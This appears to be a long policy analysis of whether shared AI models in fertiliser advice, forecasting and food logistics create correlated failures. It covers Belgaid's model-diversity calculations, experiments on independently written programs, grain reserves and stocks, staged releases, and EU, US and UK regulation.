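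The world has no single food system that a shared fault could bring down, and Bernard de Raymond and colleagues warn researchers against assuming that it does. Most cereals stay in the country that grew them. Trade has also become less dependent on a few exporters since the 1980s, as new exporters such as Brazil have grown and countries with few trade links have found more suppliers. Most small farms use little or no AI, and the large farms that use the most are generally in countries where people can afford more expensive food.

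Much of this argument is right, and a famine caused by AI alone is therefore very unlikely. But two of the argument's assumptions are weaker than they seem.

Small farmers can depend on AI without owning any. A government can run a model and send the results to any mobile phone, as India did, and that one service reaches more farms than all the precision equipment in the United States. This reach was useful in 2025, but it also means that the number of farms using AI in a country can rise from very few to tens of millions in one season without showing up in any survey of farm technology.

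The other assumption is that an AI failure would arrive in an otherwise normal year, which 2026 has not been. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut nitrogen fertiliser production, and fertiliser was less affordable relative to crop prices in the spring than at any other time in the year. In August, forecasters gave a 90% chance of a very strong El Niño, among the strongest since 1950. FAO expects the first fall in world rice output in four seasons, and its rice price index rose by 4.8% in November alone. South African farmers may plant about 10% less maize.

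FAO's overall food price index was only 5.4% higher in November than a year earlier, largely because stocks were high when the year began. But stocks used to cover one loss cannot cover the next. Suppose a shared AI error removes 0.5% of the world's staples. In a quiet year, merchants would cover the loss from stocks and few people would notice. If a 3% loss to drought had already used up what merchants were willing to sell, consumers would have to cut their consumption by the whole 0.5%. At the demand elasticity of 0.05, the price would rise by another 10%.

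Bad weather also makes some AI errors more likely, so the two would coincide more often than by chance. AI weather models tend to understate extremes, and most were trained on records that begin in 1979, which include only three very strong El Niños (1982–83, 1997–98 and 2015–16). Farmers most need a good forecast in years like these, when a government that sends one forecast to the whole country has the fewest past cases to check it against.

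## Would a requirement to use different models help?

A rule requiring different models would protect food supplies from shared failures only if the models made different mistakes, and some farms would have to accept worse advice. A government could cap the share of farmland that relies on one fertiliser model, or require forecasters to build their systems separately. Hedden and Raghavan report that Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman have proposed a similar rule for hiring and lending, which would ban any one company's algorithm from dominating a whole sector.

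### When everyone uses the best algorithm

Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem shows that sharing a ranking can do harm even without a fault or a bad season. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared ranking, which is more accurate. The firms hire in random order, and the second takes the best candidate left on its list. Under two mild conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does better by using the shared ranking, whatever the other firm does, yet both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

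If both firms use the same list, the second firm gets the second name on it and is exposed to any mistakes in the list. With a separate list, the second firm would choose using a new assessment of the remaining candidates.

Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 2, 1 and 0. Each firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and a shared ranking does so 60% of the time. Under the Mallows model, a standard formula for noisy rankings, the two hires are together worth 2.47 on average if both firms use the shared ranking and 2.48 if neither does. Sharing loses about half a per cent of the value here, but each firm still prefers the shared ranking.

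*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves that the best possible arrangement is worth at most about twice what firms achieve by choosing for themselves, however many firms and sources of advice there are. This result depends on a natural assumption about the rankings, without which the loss from letting firms choose has no limit.

The theorem also depends on firms competing for candidates whom only one firm can hire, whereas a thousand farms can all apply the same dose of nitrogen. The result therefore fits grain importers bidding for the same cargo, or retailers whose software picks the same backup dairy, better than it fits farms.

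Hedden and Raghavan think that critics have overstated the case against shared algorithms. The most common complaint is that an applicant rejected by one firm will be rejected by every other firm that uses the same algorithm. They reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one, whether or not firms share an algorithm. By the same reasoning, if supermarkets all chose their growers with one algorithm, that would change which growers lost contracts but not how much food the supermarkets bought, so the complaint has little bearing on food security.

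Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously an objection about learning, which does apply to farming. Suppose people repeatedly choose between two options and always pick the one with the better record so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, everyone who sees that record drops it and never learns that it was better. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, separate groups with separate records are more likely to identify the better option than one group that shares a single record. The proof assumes that anyone can choose any option regardless of what others choose, which is false of hiring but roughly true of seed varieties and sowing dates.

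For example, a better wheat variety might have a one-in-five chance of a poor first season. If all farms follow one record, they abandon the variety 20% of the time. If five groups keep separate records and their luck is independent, all five abandon it about 0.03% of the time. A drought would hit several groups at once, so the real gain would be smaller. Hedden and Raghavan add that one shared algorithm can still learn enough if some people deviate from its advice, as many farmers do.

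### A model of farms choosing fertiliser advice

Neither argument covers the danger that many small errors in the same direction add up to a large one. Belgaid's model does. Each farm takes its fertiliser dose from one of several models. Let r_m be the average squared error of model m, and q_m the share of farms that use it. As before, ρ is the correlation between the errors of two farms on the same model, which equals the common share of the squared error. Write r̄ for the average squared error across all n farms. The expected loss is

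$$L=\frac{\bar r}{2}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,V,\qquad V=\rho\sum_m r_m\,q_m^{2}+(1-\rho)\,\frac{\bar r}{n}.$$

The first term is each farm's private loss from its own wrong dose. The second is a penalty on V, the expected square of the farms' average error. The penalty represents harm that the farms cause together, for example through fertiliser markets or water pollution. It has weight λ, so at λ = 20 an error in the average dose of all farms counts 20 times as much as an equal error on one farm.

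If all the models are equally accurate, the common part of the penalty is proportional to the concentration index (HHI), the sum of the squared shares. With ρ = 0.25 and λ = 20, spreading farms evenly over three such models cuts the HHI from 1 to one third and the total loss by 56%.

Usually one model is better than the rest. Moving a small share x of farms from the best model to the second-best adds (r₂ − r₁)x/2 to the private loss. It also lowers the penalty by about λρr₁x, because the best model's squared share falls from 1 to roughly 1 − 2x. The move is worthwhile if

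$$\lambda>\frac{r_2-r_1}{2\rho r_1}.$$

For silage maize, which farmers grow as cattle feed, r₁ is 0.00573 and r₂ is 0.00672. With ρ = 0.25, the threshold is 0.35, so even a light penalty would justify some variety in the models used. For irrigated wheat, the second-best model has more than twice the squared error of the best, and the threshold is 2.34.

Belgaid applied this to nine model families and five Moroccan cereal systems. For each crop, he took the three most accurate models and looked for the mix with the lowest loss, allowing the average squared error to rise by at most 10%. With λ = 20, ρ = 0.25 and 10,000 farms, the modelled loss fell by 19.4% on average, with a range of 10.9–41.5%.

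| Crop | Threshold for λ | Farms still on the best model | Cut in modelled loss | Correlation above which a second model cannot help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silage maize | 0.35 | 57% | 41.5% | 0.92 |
| Grain maize | 1.12 | 82% | 21.3% | 0.80 |
| Rainfed wheat | 2.08 | 90% | 12.0% | 0.70 |
| Rainfed barley | 2.22 | 91% | 11.3% | 0.69 |
| Irrigated wheat | 2.34 | 92% | 10.9% | 0.68 |

The last column follows from the model when the common errors of different AI models have correlation κ. Moving farms to the second AI model lowers the penalty only if κ is below √(r₁/r₂), however heavy the penalty is. A less accurate AI model that makes mostly the same mistakes adds error without offsetting any.

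In Belgaid's tests, the gains were 1–16% at κ = 0.5 and had practically vanished at κ = 0.95. Studies of AI weather models and language models have found error correlations of around 0.5 or 0.6, though on other tasks.

Splitting the farms equally among the three models does not solve the problem either. It raised the average squared error by 23–99%, and for grain maize and rainfed wheat it reduced the total loss less than the capped mix did.

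The percentages depend on values of λ, ρ and κ that Belgaid chose as illustrations, and he measured no yields, profits or pollution. Nobody has estimated how much harm the farms' combined error would do. If it did none (λ = 0), the best policy would be for everyone to use the most accurate model.

### Nine copies of one adviser

The models in the calculation are also less varied than their names suggest. Belgaid, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report on the Turba Fertilizer Machine Learning Stack in Morocco*, explain that all nine families learned to reproduce the recommendations of Fertimap, Morocco's national fertiliser advice system, from the same six inputs: longitude, latitude and four soil measurements. The r values therefore measure how far each model departs from Fertimap, but how far Fertimap's recommendations are from the best dose is unknown.

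The models reproduce Fertimap's recommendations very closely. For rainfed wheat, the best one differs from Fertimap by an average of 0.06 kilograms per hectare. If Fertimap recommends 10 kilograms too little on some soil, all nine models will recommend about 10 kilograms too little there.

Suppose Fertimap's own typical error is 10 kilograms per hectare, and two models each depart from Fertimap by a typical 1.5 kilograms, about the figure for silage maize, in unrelated ways. The correlation between the two models' true errors is then 100/(100 + 2.25), or 0.98, so using both gains almost nothing. A regulator who counted model families would see nine choices but could miss the error they share, much as someone counting maize hybrids on American farms in 1969 could have missed the disease weakness that most of them shared.

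The largest gain also comes from some of the smallest datasets. The silage maize models learned from 271 locations, compared with 43,825 for each wheat system. The researchers tested every model on sites randomly chosen from the same map, so a test site often had training sites nearby. They warn that this method reveals little about accuracy in new regions or years, and cite earlier Moroccan work in which a yield model explained 96% of the variation in a random test but only 17% when tested across time. Many farms are likely to share the errors that appear when the season changes.

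### Programs written separately that failed together

Decades ago, software engineers tried having separate teams each write a program for the same task, running the programs side by side and accepting the majority's answer. If the programs make errors independently, a wrong majority is very rare.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, told not to discuss the project with one another, wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 test cases, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more.

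The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as expected if their errors were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

The students had made the same mistakes independently. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everybody, and that compilers and tests tend to catch the mistakes peculiar to one program, so the mistakes that remain are disproportionately shared ones. Fertiliser models that pass the same benchmark could likewise share the mistakes it misses.

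Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. At least two programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many programs written in different languages and by different companies' tools failed on exactly the same cases, usually because they calculated the wrong kind of circle around three points. Two rival farm apps could contain the same fault without sharing any code if each company's coding agent misread the same agronomic formula in the same way.

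Variety still helped when Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and let each group vote. The average number of failures per million cases fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and the worst result fell from 10,469 to 419. The other two programs could outvote a rare very bad one, but voting could not remove failures that the majority shared.

### What a useful rule would measure

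The effect of variety on a region's error depends on the concentration of users and on how closely the models' common errors agree. If the models are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation κ, the variance of the common error across the region is proportional to

$$\sum_m q_m^2+\kappa\sum_{m\neq m'}q_mq_{m'}=\kappa+(1-\kappa)\,\mathrm{HHI}.$$

The HHI is a good measure only when κ is zero. When κ is close to 1, the expression stays near 1 however many suppliers there are.

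In the earlier example of 10,000 farms with 20% errors and ρ = 0.25, a single shared model left the region's average dose off by about 10%. The table gives the corresponding error when the farms divide equally among several models.

| Models in use | κ = 0 | κ = 0.5 | κ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 8.7% | 9.9% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 8.2% | 9.8% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 7.4% | 9.8% |

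Two models with independent errors protect the region better than ten whose errors correlate at 0.5. Requiring ten vendors could therefore help less than requiring a second model whose errors are independent of the first's.

Measuring κ is hard, partly because all users of a model share one error each season, so a regulator gets only five observations in five seasons. If the estimated correlation were 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.7 to 0.96. Thirty seasons would narrow it to between 0.2 and 0.7, but few suppliers will keep a model unchanged for thirty years.

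A regulator could instead use long field experiments to test current models on past seasons. *Accurate prediction is not profitable advice* (Wang and Yang, 2026) scored nitrogen advice for winter wheat against 892 measured yield curves from two English sites, with 53 and 43 harvest years. Each curve shows what different doses would have yielded in that field and year, so a regulator could detect an error even if all the models made it. The test seasons must be kept out of the training data, and results from two English sites are weak evidence about Morocco.

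Whether models look independent also depends on how correlation is measured. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) re-examined 72 language models that earlier work had found to agree too often. Once the analysis allowed for some questions being harder than others, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. The result also depended on which models were compared. OpenAI's models did not look correlated when compared only with one another, because the method attributed their shared mistakes to hard questions. A supplier could choose the difficulty adjustment or comparison group that makes its products look independent.

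For food supply, the regulator can avoid part of this dispute. If two models both recommend too little nitrogen in wet years, the harvest suffers whether they share a flaw or wet years are hard for any model. The rule should therefore use the models' errors against measured yields, without adjusting for difficulty. The adjusted figure still helps developers judge whether a differently built model could do better.

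Suppliers could also easily game a target for correlation alone. If a supplier in the fertiliser example added random noise that doubled the farm-specific part of the squared error, ρ would fall from 0.25 to 0.14. Every farm would get worse advice, and the region's average would still be off by 10%. A regulator would also need to measure the common error in kilograms.

### Different models, same data

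Models built in different ways can still have the same gap if they are trained on the same data. Suppose one field in a thousand has an unusual soil, and a country has run fertiliser trials on 1,000 randomly chosen fields. There is a 37% chance that none of the trials was on that soil, in which case no model can learn about it from them. With 5,000 trials, the chance falls to 0.7%.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* proves a general version of this result. When errors come from a gap in the training data, running several models "provides false security unless backed by genuinely independent data streams". Retraining the same model from a different random start helps only if the error came from chance in training.

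The paper also considers dividing one dataset between two models. In some settings this makes it less likely that both are wrong, even though each is less accurate alone. Dividing the data would not help with the unusual soil. With 500 trials each, there would be a 37% chance that both models miss it, as before, and a 61% chance that any given model does. New trials on neglected soils would help more than a rule about who may use the existing ones.

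For the same reason, requiring each country to use two AI weather models would achieve little if both were trained on ERA5, as nearly all such models are.

### One model per farm, or several on every farm?

A rule could require different farms to use different models, or each farm to use the average output of several. Hedden and Raghavan favour averaging in principle. In their hiring simulations, firms that shared an average of many independent estimates chose better candidates than firms that each used their own estimate, and both did better than firms that shared a single estimate.

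The same holds for fertiliser. Suppose two models each have 20% errors, and both the common and the farm-specific parts of their errors correlate at 0.5. If half the farms use each model, each farm's error is still 20% and the region's average is off by 8.7%. If every farm averages the two models, the region's average is still off by 8.7%, but each farm's error falls to 17.3%.

Averaging also does better if one model fails badly. Suppose a faulty update makes one of two models recommend half the right nitrogen dose. With the yield curve used earlier, farms that follow it lose 13% of their crop. If half the region follows it, the region loses 6.5%. If every farm averages the two models, they all apply three-quarters of the right dose and the region loses 4.3%. Fertiliser has diminishing returns, so a moderate shortfall on every farm reduces the harvest less than a large shortfall on half of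 them.

Averaging the models' answers doesn't make sense for some decisions. If one model forecasts the start of the monsoon on 5 June and another on 25 June, sowing on 15 June may suit neither forecast. Averaging also needs a program to combine the answers, and a fault in that program or an attack on it would affect every farm. If each half of the farms used a separate service instead, a failure in one service would leave the other half working.

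Using separate models also makes errors easier to notice. If maize looks pale on farms that use one model and green on neighbouring farms that use another, the supplier has a reason to check before harvest. Averaging the models' outputs hides this contrast unless the service also reports how much they disagree. Wang and Yang found that disagreement among six models gave some warning of a wrong dose, with a rank correlation of 0.48 between disagreement and actual error. Disagreement cannot reveal a mistake that all six models make.

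Their results also show that the choice of sources matters more than the number. Averaging repeated training runs of one model increased the profit lost to wrong doses by 12%. Britain's standard guide, RB209, did better than all six machine-learning models at ordinary prices, but its recommended dose does not change with prices. When fertiliser became expensive, the most profitable dose fell from 219 kilograms per hectare to as little as 174, and the guide needed an emergency revision in 2022. At such prices it gave the worst advice of all, so growers who followed it made the same error even though no AI was involved.

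Adding a cautious machine-learning correction to the guide's dose left the typical loss about the same but reduced the number of large losses from 42 to 37 in roughly 340 cases. This small improvement comes from combining two sources that fail under different conditions.

### Who would pay, and who could enforce it

Belgaid's 10% limit applies to the average farm, so a few farms could bear most of the loss in accuracy. In irrigated wheat, 92% of farms would keep the best model, while most of the others would move to one whose typical error is 47% larger. Those farmers would reasonably ask why they should get worse advice to provide variety for everyone else.

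Wang and Yang found that a nitrogen dose 20 kilograms per hectare away from the best one typically reduced the harvest by 0.023 tonnes of grain per hectare, worth less than £5 at £200 a tonne. A second model is therefore affordable, but using different models would prevent little loss from ordinary dosing errors. The case for requiring them is stronger where mistakes do much more harm, as with sowing dates or famine warnings.

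Someone must also build and maintain the alternative models. Knight and Leveson doubted that many projects could afford to duplicate all their software, and expected engineers to duplicate only the functions whose failure would do the most damage. They also noted that extra components can make a system less reliable, because each one can fail. A small country with few agronomists might do better with one well-tested model than with two neglected ones.

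A farmer has no reason to volunteer to use a different model if it is less accurate, because the farm bears the full cost and receives almost none of the benefit to the region. A subsidy could make up the difference, but the government would first need to know which model each farm uses, and USDA's surveys do not record this. Competition authorities know how to calculate market shares, but they would count two brands built on the same model as two choices unless suppliers had to disclose the underlying model and its training data.

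Belgaid suggests that a central adviser could assign models to farms, whereas in a market each farm would choose its own. A ministry that already sends forecasts to millions of farmers could do this without policing anyone, for example by giving neighbouring districts forecasts from different models. But if one model later proved worse, the ministry would have to explain to half its farmers why they had received it. It would be easier to defend sending everyone a combined forecast that includes the odds and shows how much its sources disagree.

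## Which other safeguards exist, and what does the law require?

Most other safeguards limit the damage when a shared model fails, but still allow farms and food companies to share one. The table matches each safeguard to the three ways failures come to happen at the same time.

| Safeguard | Common cause | Cascade | Similar reactions | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public grain reserves | Replace part of a lost harvest | Supply mills while a port is closed | Calm panic buying, or add to it if governments fill them in a bad year | Taxpayers |
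| Larger commercial stocks | Cover days or weeks | Keep the next firm supplied | Worsen a rush if firms build them up together | Businesses, then shoppers |
| Manual operation and offline records | Keep planters and deliveries going | Stop an outage from reaching shops | Little effect | Businesses |
| Staged release of updates | Confines a fault to the first users | Little effect | Little effect | Suppliers, and users who wait |
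| Limits on automatic actions | Cap a wrong dose or order | Little effect | Slow a rush to buy or sell | Users whose sensible orders the limit blocks |
| Stress tests of shared suppliers | Reveal who shares a supplier | Show which firm would stop next | Reveal backup plans that rely on the same lorries | Large firms and the regulator |
| Incident reporting | Warns other users of the same system | Gives the next firm time to prepare | Can start a rush if firms react together | Firms and the regulator |
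| Closed trial farms | Find faults before release | Little effect | Little effect, because one farm cannot show how thousands react | Developers or taxpayers |

### Grain reserves and commercial stocks

A grain reserve helps whatever caused the loss of supply, so a government does not have to predict which AI error will occur. Finland's government owns enough grain for about nine months of consumption, according to *Resilience of the food supply chain to disruptions* (2026), a study by Britain's National Audit Office. Private companies store the grain under contracts that they compete for every four years, and a small share of an energy tax pays for it. Sweden has begun to build a reserve and is considering mobile mills to process the grain. Norway can require companies to hold more food, and pays them to do so. In April, a minister told Parliament that Britain has no national food stockpile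 and no current plans for one, according to Parallel Parliament's *Food Supply* (2026).

The watchdog did not check how well these measures work. The best evidence that reserves work comes from past panics, such as the one in 2008 that Japan calmed by offering to release rice.

Grain reserves rarely save enough on imports to cover their cost. Suppose a country imports 10 million tonnes of wheat a year and stores a quarter of that. At October's price of $231 a tonne, the stored grain costs about $580 million. If interest is 5% and storage costs $30 a tonne, keeping it costs about $104 million a year. When the price rises by 50% for six months, using the reserve instead of buying saves about $290 million. The country would need such a spike about every three years to break even, so the case for a reserve depends on the hunger and panic it prevents.

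Filling reserves can raise prices. If every importing country added a month's imports to its stores in the same year, they would take about 1.4% of the world's cereals off the market. Under the elasticities used earlier, the price would rise by about 9%, and by more if farmers had no time to respond. If the same purchases were spread over five years, they would raise prices by less than 2%.

Commercial stocks are closer to shoppers. British shops hold little or no stock on site, according to the National Audit Office, while manufacturers and cold stores hold some. British households spent £148 billion on food in 2025, excluding eating out. If a third of that went on food that keeps, such as pasta, tins and frozen vegetables, an extra week's supply would be worth about £950 million. If holding stock for a year costs 20% of its value, this would cost about £190 million a year, which is 0.13%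 of the food bill, or about £7 per household. Shoppers would pay it through higher prices unless the government paid, as in Norway.

The gaps at Morrisons in 2024 were in fresh food, so an extra week of pasta would not have filled them. Any legal minimum stock would also need rules on when companies may sell it, because a reserve helps only if it can be used.

Households have their own food stocks. In a 2025 government survey, 66% of respondents said they had enough food to last about three days without cooking. The people most at risk in an outage often lack the money or cupboard space for more.

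### Working by hand

The best-tested safeguard against an outage is manual work, which kept much of the food moving when United Natural Foods lost its network in 2025. Staff can order by hand only if they know what is in stock and whom to call. The cheapest preparation is therefore to copy stock lists, routes and phone numbers every day, on paper or to a computer outside the main network.

A warehouse that runs 300 shifts a year would lose only 0.13% of its yearly output if it practised working by hand for one shift, at 60% of its normal speed. In the earlier example of a week-long outage at half of a country's supermarkets, raising manual deliveries from 60% to 80% of normal would halve the shortage.

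Equipment needs a fallback too. A thermometer with its own alarm would warn a shop of a warm refrigerator even if an attacker had made the controller report a normal temperature. A planter with a manual switch can keep working without satellite steering. These fallbacks don't help against a wrong forecast or dose, because nobody knows to switch.

### Testing before release, and limits afterwards

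CrowdStrike sent its faulty July 2024 update to customers everywhere at once, and afterwards promised to release such updates in stages. A first stage of 1% would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million, provided that someone noticed the crashes and stopped the release.

Faults in farm advice take longer to appear. Suppose an update lowers the nitrogen dose by 11%, which reduces yields by 1.4%, and yields vary by 15% from farm to farm for other reasons. To have an 80% chance of detecting the loss, the supplier would need about 1,800 farms on each of the old and new versions. If each farmer tried both versions side by side in one field, and the difference between strips varied by only 5%, about 100 fields would be enough.

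The result would still come only at harvest, so everyone else would wait a year for the update. If the update corrects dosing errors of about 20 kilograms, waiting costs less than £5 a hectare by Wang and Yang's figures. Suppliers should release security fixes faster, in stages lasting hours, because attackers can exploit a known weakness while users wait.

The risk researchers who warned in 2022 about shared farm platforms proposed testing new systems first on closed, closely monitored farms, where friendly hackers could attack them, and compared this with the safety rules for genetically modified organisms. The EU and several member states already fund AgrifoodTEF, a network of test sites for farm AI and robots, with about €60 million over five years. Such sites are good at revealing security holes, jammed machines and mixed-up units of measurement, but worse at revealing errors that depend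 on the weather. A fault that appears in one season out of ten would escape a three-season trial 73% of the time.

Some faults will get through, so it helps to limit what software can do without confirmation. For example, a spreader could require the farmer to confirm any dose more than 20% below the farm's usual one. With the yield curve used earlier, a faulty service could then reduce the farm's crop by about 3%, instead of 13% if it halved the dose. A refrigerator could have a built-in limit on defrosting time that no remote command can change. Limits on orders work like the daily price limits on grain exchanges, or the fixed budget that reduced AI agents' costs in the Beer Game.

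A cap on orders does harm on days when a large change is right. It would have held back supermarkets in March 2020, so someone must be able to lift it quickly. That person may also start approving requests without checking them, a risk that Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) raise in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. They argue that reviewing the decisions of autonomous AI after the event does little to control risk. They also point out that developers know a model's weaknesses and customers know how they will use it, but neither knows both. A fertiliser dealer can hardly set a sensible limit unless the developer explains how the model tends to fail.

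### Stress tests and incident reports

In a stress test, companies describe what they would do if a supplier stopped for, say, two weeks, and the organisers check whether all the plans could be carried out at once. Suppose five wholesalers each plan to hire 200 lorries in an emergency from the same firm, which has 300. Each plan looks sound alone, but together the wholesalers would need 1,000 lorries.

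Since 2023 Britain's food ministry, Defra, has taken part in seven exercises relevant to food, four of them about cyber incidents. According to the National Audit Office, only one of the seven involved food companies. A 2023 exercise on a national power cut showed that many government plans were insufficient, and Defra has not properly tested the changes it made afterwards. In 2024 it decided that a full emergency food plan would cost too much for the level of risk, and it is now writing a more basic one.

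Companies would also need permission to help one another. During the pandemic, a ministry other than Defra had to relax competition law before supermarkets could coordinate. Defra also has no power to direct food businesses in an emergency.

Incident reports warn other users of a shared system. In 2024, they could have told farmers that a solar storm was causing their tractors' problems. A warning about a refrigerator controller helps a shop only if the shop knows which controller it has.

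A warning must also be believable. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports a survey in which 46% of British adults had doubted whether a message they received was genuine. The company behind the survey sells email services, but the problem is real, because fraudsters also send messages telling people to change their passwords immediately. Companies can agree in advance on a telephone number for checking warnings.

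### The law in the European Union

The EU's AI Act does not list food supply as a high-risk use of AI, even when one model advises half of Europe's wheat farmers or orders food for ten supermarket chains. Its entry on critical infrastructure covers AI that performs a safety function in digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act does list AI that decides who qualifies for essential public benefits, which would probably include state food aid.

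The duties, which include risk management, accuracy testing and human oversight, do not yet apply even to the uses on the list. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts. The European Commission can add uses under the existing headings if they are about as risky as those already listed, so it could add food supply under the critical infrastructure heading without a new Act.

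The AI Act also has rules for "systemic risk", but they apply to developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, mainly those that used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model. Hacker and colleagues object that this threshold can miss smaller systems that critical infrastructure depends on. A fertiliser model trained on data from a few thousand fields is far below the threshold.

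Two other EU laws do cover food companies. NIS2, a cybersecurity directive, applies to medium-sized and larger food wholesalers and industrial food producers, roughly those with 50 or more staff. These companies must manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and plan for backups and recovery. They must warn the authorities of a significant incident within 24 hours, send a fuller notification within 72 hours and submit a final report within a month.

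The NIS2 directive normally puts food companies in its lower tier of "important" entities, although a British MP said it treats food production as an essential sector, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fifth sitting) Debate* (2026). Authorities inspect important entities mainly when they have signs of a breach. Fines can still reach €7 million or 1.4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

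The Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers physical threats such as floods, sabotage and power cuts. Governments had until July 2026 to identify critical companies in several sectors, including large-scale food production and wholesale distribution. Those companies then have nine months to assess their risks and ten months to take measures, such as finding alternative supply chains. For companies named at the deadline, the duties start around mid-2027.

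These directives deal with interruptions and security breaches. If an ordering model underestimated demand at every chain that used it, the computers would still be working as designed, so the supplier would probably have nothing to report.

### The law in the United States and Britain

A 2022 US law will require companies in the country's 16 critical infrastructure sectors, which include food and agriculture, to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The requirement starts only when the federal cybersecurity agency's final rule takes effect, and in 2025 the agency delayed that rule to May 2026. The draft rule would exempt food companies that count as small businesses.

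Members of both parties reintroduced the Farm and Food Cybersecurity Act in February 2025. It would have the Department of Agriculture study threats to the sector every two years and run a yearly crisis exercise for five years, but would not require companies to improve their defences. It had not become law by early 2026.

Britain's main cybersecurity rules date from 2018 and cover energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend them to data centres and to companies that manage other firms' computer systems. According to Business Quarter, they would have to report incidents within 24 hours and again within 72 hours, then tell customers likely to be affected. The House of Commons considered changes from the House of Lords on 24 November, and the bill returns to the Lords on 7 December.

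The bill does not cover food. In February a committee of MPs debated a clause that would have added the food supply chain and made the environment secretary its regulator (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 24*, 2026). The minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs that the bill was for services whose loss would be an imminent threat to life or the economy (TheyWorkForYou, *Examination of Witness*). He thought the food market was too competitive and diverse to qualify. In November a Lords committee urged ministers to widen the scope of cyber regulation (Martin, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, 2026).

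The bill would still help grocers indirectly, because a hosting company that serves them might have to report an attack and warn them. An amendment of 19 October would help the government learn how AI cyber incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. In August, *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that ministers were also considering a ban on buying from risky vendors. Such a ban would target suppliers that might be hostile and do little about a trusted supplier that everyone uses, such as the Danish maker of the French refrigerator controllers.

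Parliament's Public Accounts Committee is examining food supply separately and has announced evidence sessions for 12 and 15 October with retailers, manufacturers, a farmer, academics and Defra officials (*Resilience of the UK's food supply to disruptions*, 2026). One of the academics, Neil Ward, wants a national food resilience strategy and better protection of critical food infrastructure (FarmingUK, *Britain unprepared for major food supply crisis, expert warns*, 2026). Another, Tim Lang, called in July for a food resilience law (Grylls, *Prof Tim Lang calls for UK food security resilience law*, 2026).

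### What banks must do that food companies need not

Banks in the EU face stricter rules on shared suppliers. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, every bank and insurer must keep a register of its contracts for technology services and report it to its supervisor. EU regulators combine the registers to see which suppliers many institutions depend on. They then designate suppliers as critical based on how much damage a failure would do and how easily customers could switch. The first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

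Regulators can demand documents from a critical supplier, inspect it and recommend changes. If it withholds information, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. A supplier may reject a recommendation, but as a last resort national authorities can make banks stop using that supplier. Suppliers pay for the supervision through fees.

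A food equivalent would start with the register. Finland's government already keeps a register of about 1,500 companies that it considers critical to society, including food companies, and exchanges monthly situation reports with them. In Britain, Defra has designated no food site as critical, and it began work on mapping key sites only in late 2025, starting with supermarket distribution centres. A map of sites would not show the software they use, so the register would also have to name each software supplier, the underlying model and what the company uses it for.

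The regulator would then need a threshold based on reach. The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. By analogy, a food regulator could designate any service that sets doses on a tenth of a major crop's area or orders a tenth of a country's groceries. It would also need power over suppliers abroad, a definition of an incident that includes widespread wrong advice, and staff able to judge a model. HLPE-FSN argues that public bodies have too few people with both the technical and policy skills to buy, audit and challenge such systems.

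Full bank-style supervision would be disproportionate for most food companies. A supermarket's rivals gain customers when it closes, whereas a failed bank's debts can bring down other banks. Narayan's argument about competition is therefore sound for shops. It is weaker for their suppliers, since competing French chains lost refrigeration on the same night.

A register and a yearly stress test for the largest chains, wholesalers and their software suppliers would be proportionate. In Britain they would probably cover a few dozen companies, because a few chains sell most of the groceries. Running them would take a modest number of officials. Defra's whole team for food supply resilience grew from 6.5 to 16.5 full-time staff in May 2026. Farms should not be included, since their software suppliers could report for them.

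### Would safeguards make food more expensive?

Food companies hold small stocks and share suppliers because it is cheaper, and shoppers benefit. Suppose a set of safeguards prevents a 5% rise in food prices that would otherwise last for one year in every twenty. The safeguards save families an average of 0.25% of their food spending, so families lose if the safeguards add more than that to prices every year. The extra week of commercial stock, at 0.13%, would be worthwhile only if it prevented about half of such a rise. Poor families may gain more than this average, because a sudden rise does more harm than a small permanent one they can adjust to.

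The European Commission estimated in 2020 that companies newly covered by the NIS2 rules would have to increase their computer security spending by up to 22% in the first years. Large companies can spread such costs over more sales, so strict rules could drive out small suppliers and leave more of the market dependent on the remaining ones.

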